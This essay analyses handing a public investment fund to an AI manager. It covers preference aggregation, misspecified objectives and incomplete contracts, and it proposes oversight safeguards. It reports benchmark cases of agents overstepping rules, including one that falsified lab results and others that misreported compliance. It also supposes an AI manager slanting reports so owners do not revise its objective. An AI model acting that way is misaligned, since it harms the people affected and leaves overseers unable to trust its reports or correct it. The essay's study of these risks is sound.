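Moving from A to B costs 0.2 points of return and adds 10 units of benefit, which is worthwhile for anyone with a rate above 0.02. Moving from B to C costs 0.3 points and adds only 6 units, so it is worthwhile only for those with a rate above 0.05.

Suppose 40 percent of owners have a rate of 0.01, 25 percent a rate of 0.03 and 35 percent a rate of 0.12. The most common first choice is A. The median rate is 0.03, which leads to B. The mean is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.35 × 0.12 = 0.0535, which leads to C. The same honest answers can justify any of the three portfolios, so the objective should state the aggregation rule.

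A strong argument for the median is that it picks B, which beats A by 60 percent to 40 in a direct vote and C by 65 to 35. The argument for the mean is that it counts how much people care, and C does have the highest average score, 4.36 against 4.34 for B. But that lead is tiny. If the keenest owners had a rate of 0.11 instead of 0.12, the mean would be exactly 0.05, and B and C would tie. Owners who want C can also push up the mean, but not the median, by exaggerating.

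The median is also easier to find than the mean. The fund could ask each owner to choose between A and B and then between B and C, much as Dutch pension providers do with risky and steady incomes. The answers would show that the median rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, which is enough to pick B. The fund could not calculate the mean from them, because an owner who prefers C might have a rate of 0.06 or 6.

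Some owners would refuse to own a maker of cluster bombs whatever it earned. Only a limit can express that refusal, because a high enough return outweighs any finite weight. The mandate also has to name the measure of benefit, because rating firms can disagree. If one firm finds 16 units of benefit in C and another finds 8, owners with a rate of 0.12 should get C under the first firm's figures and B under the second's. Counting future owners can also change the choice. If parliament gave them a quarter of the total weight and assumed a rate of 0.12 for them, the median would rise to 0.12 and the fund would move to C, although no living owner had changed her mind.

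### What a vote to "expand" reveals

Suppose the fund holds A and asks its owners whether to expand social investing. Owners could read the same ballot paper as proposing either B or C. If they take it to mean B, 60 percent vote yes. If they take it to mean C, only 35 percent vote yes, because an owner needs a rate above 0.5/16, or about 0.031, to gain from the change.

Even when everyone understands the question, a yes vote only puts a lower bound on the rate, as does the choice of a voting policy. The vote for B shows that the median owner's rate is above 0.02, but it could be 0.03 or 0.3. The Dutch pension fund's vote on impact investing also left the amount open, so its board had to choose it. A second vote, on moving from B to C, would fail, which would show that the median rate is below 0.05.

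A range of 0.02 to 0.05 is all a manager needs to choose among these three portfolios. If the manager finds a fourth, D, with a return of 3.0 and 40 units of benefit, the range is no longer enough. D beats B for owners with a rate above 0.027, so B is now better for some owners in the range and D for others. Each new portfolio can split the range again. A system that compares thousands of portfolios therefore needs a more exact rate than a committee that compares three.

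### What the objective leaves out

A more serious problem arises when the objective omits something the owners value. Suppose the manager discovers portfolio E, which returns 4.3 and provides 12 units of benefit, partly because its mining companies save money on safety. At a rate of 0.03, E scores 4.66 and easily beats B. But if the owners would also give up 0.03 points of return to prevent each unit of injury, and E causes 25 units, E is worth only 3.91 to them, which is worse than B and even A. A manager who knows only A, B and C cannot make this mistake, but a better manager finds E because the savings raise the return and the objective leaves out the injuries.

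Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several features of the world, but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The features draw on common resources, so the machine can eventually improve one only by worsening another. If the machine's changes settle down at some point, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted feature a little, use the freed resources for an included one, and score higher.

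Their example is a website that ranks posts by four features. The sum of the features' squares cannot exceed 100, and the person values the sum of the features. Suppose each feature starts at 4, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. A machine told to raise the first two starts by using the unused resources, which lifts both to 5.8 and the total to 19.7. Someone who checked at this stage would see only improvement. The machine then takes from the other two features until they reach zero, which raises the first two to 7.1 but reduces the total to 14.1, below where it started.

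Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss is unlimited under three conditions. First, pushing any feature far enough must make the world either impossible or worse than any level the person might accept, which is typical when each extra unit of a feature is worth less or takes more resources than the last. Second, at least one feature that the objective leaves out must be able to fall very far. Third, the objective must stay the same while the machine optimises without end.

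Norway's fund is far from meeting those conditions. It has to stay close to its benchmark and owns only a small part of the world's companies, so it could hardly drive anything to its minimum. It could still drift towards companies whose costs its objective omits, until it reached a limit. For such a fund, the theorem predicts the direction of the error but gives little information about its size. Each limit that a government removes to give an AI manager more freedom brings the fund closer to the theorem's conditions.

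*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models a designer who sends a message about what she wants and an extremely capable agent that maximises an objective built from it. Under its conditions, a fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the message is impractically long. Owners' answers are short. The winner among four options on a ballot conveys at most two bits, and a rate rounded to one of a hundred values conveys fewer than seven. The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and can act on it freely. No fund manager fits that description, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a longer questionnaire would make it safe to remove the limits.

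### Contracts have the same gaps

Economists faced this problem long before AI. A complete contract would specify a person's duties and pay in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that almost nobody can write one. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People fail to foresee events, find it too expensive to write everything down, or leave out what a court could not verify. Designers of AI objectives leave gaps for much the same reasons, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models.

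Oliver Hart helped develop the theory of incomplete contracts in the 1980s, and his later work with Zingales on shareholders' welfare supports much of the case for asking owners. The theory's central question is who decides when the contract doesn't cover a situation. For a public fund, that could be the ministry, a panel of owners or the AI manager. If the mandate doesn't name one of them, the manager decides in practice.

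Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take another lesson from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991). Paying teachers by test scores encourages them to neglect whatever the tests miss, so a flat salary may be better even though scores are easy to measure. A fund can measure its return every day, while it may measure social benefit once a year by a method that half the experts reject. If it rewards its manager strongly for return and adds only a general duty to be responsible, it should expect a high return and little social benefit. It may do better to ask for a satisfactory return than for the highest one.

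People also rely on law, custom and the fear of embarrassment to fill gaps in contracts. A mover paid by the box will walk around a vase that her contract doesn't mention, but a robot rewarded for each box, with no penalty for breakage, will knock it over. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that engineers would have to build systems able to consult such outside norms. Language models have since learned a great deal about these norms from text, but it is still an open question whether they act on that knowledge.

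### How well AI agents keep to written rules

AI models differ widely in how often they break rules to reach a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated jobs, each with a target to reach and rules to respect. In one job, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model decided, without evidence, that the other 25 patients' laboratory results were typing errors, and changed them. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 committed them in 62.8 percent of its runs. Most models committed them in at least 25 percent of runs. A fund's return target puts the same kind of pressure on its manager. However, only four of the jobs were in finance, and Li and colleagues warn against reading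 the rates as forecasts of real incidents.

A mandate is also long, and many of its rules apply at once. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in fictional companies, governed by handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. Programs checked whether each agent had done what its handbook required and nothing that it forbade. The best of 30 model configurations passed every check in 36.2 percent of trials. With about 13 checks per task, an agent that passed each one 92 percent of the time, independently, would do about as well. So the agents got most things right, but a fund that breaks one of 13 limits has still broken its mandate. Some agents made a required check and then acted against its result. Others obeyed an emailed request from someone the handbook gave no authority to make it.

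Where the rule appears also matters. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 open models (which anyone can download) on tasks that nobody could finish without breaking a rule. They put the same rule either in an internal document or in the user's instruction. In half of the runs, they also told the agent to finish the work, and told it to continue whenever it stopped early.

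| Runs in which the agent broke the rule | No pressure to finish | Pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Same rule in the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

When agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3 percent of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. In a sample reviewed by another model, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 89 percent of cases. Agents usually gave the user's goal as their reason for doing so. A fund that tells an AI manager to pursue the highest return and puts the limits in an appendix would be copying the worst arrangement in this experiment.

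Models also follow rules less well when the rules go against their default behavior. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested coding agents, and all 12 model versions did worse on such rules, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. If a model aims for the highest return by default, an instruction to accept a lower return is probably a rule of this kind.

Developers face the same conflict between finishing the job and staying within limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", and in some tests it also misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become better at finishing tasks but sometimes went on without asking permission, and Jain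 described the balance between the two as difficult (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside an explicitly stated scope in simulations with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

A fund would choose one of the better models, so the averages across models overstate its risk. GLM 5.3 broke only 1 percent of the document rules in Lee and colleagues' test, even under pressure. But if an AI manager made 1,000 decisions a year in situations like those and failed in 1 percent of them, it would still break its mandate about ten times a year.

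### A written mandate that the AI interprets

One way to handle gaps in the mandate is to write it in ordinary language, include the owners' reasons, and let the AI work out what they imply for cases nobody foresaw. This uses what language models know about people's norms, and it suits citizens' panels, which mostly produce prose.

The main evidence on interpretation comes from the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested models on scenarios in which two principles conflict. It found contradictions in OpenAI's document, and principles so vague that the company's models gave different but defensible answers. According to the summary in *Mind the Gap* (2026), strong disagreement between models was a good predictor of a flaw in the document. A mandate that calls for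 "responsible" management would presumably cause similar disagreement.

That finding also suggests an easy way to test a mandate before a fund adopts it. The fund could give the draft to several models along with a few hundred invented investments. Where the models disagree, the text has a gap, and the fund can put those cases to a panel of owners. The disputed cases would show the panel which details a manager needs. Panels in the Netherlands and Norway produced vague sentences partly because nobody showed them this.

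Whether the AI then follows the mandate is harder to measure, because someone has to judge its conduct against a written text. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested eight models against published rulebooks, using other models as judges. Three judges ranked the models in the same order, but one model's score differed by as much as 0.22 between judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a test can help a fund choose between two AI managers, but it is a poor basis for certifying that one of them complies with, say, 90 percent of its mandate.

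Rhodes and Singer also found that only about a quarter of the obligations they extracted from financial conduct rules were ones that an AI system could obey or break in a single response or action. Most of the others apply to the firm, such as requirements to design its systems in a certain way. Norway's mandate is similarly written for a bank with a board, departments and outside auditors. It would need rewriting as instructions about particular acts before anyone could test an AI manager against it.

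### A manager that asks

Another reply is to build a manager that treats the stated objective as evidence of what owners want and stays uncertain about what else they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that such an agent has a reason to value human input.

For example, suppose an AI manager choosing among the three portfolios considers it equally likely that the owners' rate is 0.01 or 0.07. Without asking the owners, it uses the average, 0.04, and chooses B, which scores 4.20. If it asks first, it will choose A and score 4.00 in one case, or choose C and score 4.62 in the other, for an average of 4.31. Asking is therefore worth 0.11 points of return a year, which would be about NOK 23 billion for a fund the size of Norway's. A manager that took 0.04 as certain would also choose B, but it would calculate that asking was worth nothing, so it would never ask.

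The evidence for this reply is mostly theoretical, and the tests of current agents are not encouraging. Panavas and colleagues gave agents tasks in which they should have stopped and notified someone with authority, but the agents often continued. GPT-6.1 Astra had the same fault in OpenAI's tests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a powerful system's willingness to ask could be a sign that its aims match its owners', because a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction. They also note that a system could defeat this test by asking many harmless questions and skipping the ones that matter.

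So the fund should decide which decisions the manager has to ask about. One rule would use the range that the owners' answers support. The manager scores the candidate investments at both ends of the range and has to ask if the best one differs. With a range of 0.02 to 0.05, it could choose B over A and C without asking, but it would have to ask if it discovered D. Ordinary software could enforce this rule. Citizens cannot vote on every portfolio, so a standing panel drawn by lot could answer the questions, or the ministry could in urgent cases.

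### Delegating less

A fund can also make gaps in an AI's objective matter less by limiting what the AI can do. In Marklund and colleagues' model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still leaves owners better off than if they had no agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar result for a machine that must leave every feature its objective doesn't mention unchanged. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but nobody can list all the features it should leave alone.

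A benchmark roughly limits how far a manager can change the things a fund's objective omits. If the manager has to hold nearly the same companies as the market in nearly the same proportions, most of those things, from mine safety to regional employment, stay close to what an ordinary index investor would have. The market's level of mine safety may still be unacceptable, but the manager cannot make the fund's holdings much worse to raise its score.

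Limits can also be enforced without relying on the AI to follow them. Panavas and colleagues mention systems that turn a written policy into fixed checks on what an agent can do. A few lines of code can block any trade that would take Norway's fund above 80 percent in shares, but they can't check whether a purchase is "responsible". An AI manager could therefore have some freedom within hard limits, while people decide the cases that depend on vague terms.

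Tightly limiting an AI manager's discretion means giving up value that a more skilled manager might have added. Norway's bank has beaten its benchmark only slightly over twenty years, which suggests that a fund run this way would lose little by setting such limits. A much better system might add more, and the better its record, the more tempting it would be to widen its limits. Delegating less also does not settle the largest decision, which is the choice of benchmark.

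### When to ask again

Parties to a contract sometimes leave it incomplete on purpose because they plan to renegotiate when they know more. A fund can do the same by setting dates on which it will ask its owners again.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when repeated asking helps. At each date, the person names the features for which a little more effort would give her the most value, and the machine improves those until she chooses again. In the case with four features, the first two have risen to 5.8 while the others are still at 4, so she should name the other two next. The method guarantees an improvement at each step if the machine wastes nothing, if it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and if it doesn't obstruct the next change of objective. Without the first condition, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. If the machine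 also leaves unmentioned features alone, repeated asking leads to the best possible state.

Their condition on speed gives a rough timetable. Let r be how far the fund can move before the owners' last answers stop being a reliable guide, and let v be the most it can move in a year. The fund should then ask again within

r / v years

If citizens' answers hold until a tenth of the portfolio has changed, and the mandate allows changes of 2 percent a year, the fund can repeat its survey every five years, as Dutch pension funds do with their risk surveys. If the manager could replace 10 percent a year, the fund would need new answers every year. Slowing the manager down is easier than surveying a whole country annually, so the fund could first choose how often to survey and then set the limit on annual changes to fit.

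Owners' answers stay useful longer if they are asked for a rate instead of a portfolio. Suppose owners have chosen B, and C's expected return then rises from 3.5 to 3.7. A manager told to hold B must keep it until the next vote, but a manager given a rate of 0.03 could switch to C without asking anyone, because C now scores 4.18 against B's 4.10. Owners need to be asked again when their values change, or when something comes up that they were never asked about.

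Besides tiring voters, frequent asking can lead a fund to switch portfolios because of sampling chance. If a fund drew a new panel of 43 people each year from the owners in the three-portfolio example, about one panel in nine would have a median that picked A or C, even if no owner had changed her mind. Switching back and forth costs money. This would almost never happen with a survey of 1,000 owners. A fund that can only afford panels could require two in a row to agree before it changes the rate.

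Fulay and colleagues would let investors update their AI representatives on a rolling basis, which suits a system that represents one person. When an objective binds everybody, it is better to ask owners again on a fixed date, because otherwise whoever can mobilise them will choose the timing. The evidence for a fixed schedule is a theorem and the experience of pension funds with human managers.

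### A manager that influences its owners

Asking owners again works only if they answer freely, but they learn most of what they know about a fund from whoever manages it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe how an advanced AI system that predicts people may rewrite its objective could withhold information to keep them from doing so.

Suppose an AI manager has a rate of 0.03 and holds B, and a full report would lead the owners to raise the rate to 0.12. The fund would then move to C. Under the manager's present objective this is a loss, because C scores 3.98 and B scores 4.10. A system that planned beyond the next vote and judged its actions only by its present objective would therefore rank a report that played down the benefits of C above a complete one, and the misleading report would not need to contain any false figures.

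Scoring the manager by the new objective would only reverse the incentive. C scores 5.42 at a rate of 0.12, so a manager could raise its score by persuading owners to care more. A fund could reduce both incentives by scoring the manager only up to the date when the fund next asks its owners, valuing investments at their market price that day. Nobody can guarantee that a system trained this way would ignore what happens afterwards, so the fund also needs protection that doesn't depend on the AI's aims.

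Owners can be misled without any such planning. Panavas and colleagues found agents that claimed to have complied when they had not, and the final reports in Lee and colleagues' test often left out the violation. If an AI manager's annual report had the same faults, owners would base their next answers on false or incomplete information. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to do so in practice. Owners who knew only what the manager told them about the fund would have formal authority but little real authority.

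The most useful safeguard is an independent convener that chooses the questions, picks the experts and writes the briefing without taking instructions from the manager. Auditors should calculate return and social benefit from the original records. The AI manager should not collect or summarise the owners' answers. The Dutch pension fund's board kept control of the ballot, but Bauer and colleagues report that the fund published all the experts' contributions to its panel, so anyone can check them for bias.

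A convener may not be fully independent either, since the government that appoints it may have its own wishes for the money. The fund can at least measure the manager's influence. Before a survey, it could send the manager's briefing to a random half of the owners and the convener's to the other half. It would then ask everyone to choose between A and B and between B and C. If the two halves differ by more than chance would explain, the fund should publish both briefings and both results, and use only the answers from owners who were sent the convener's briefing.
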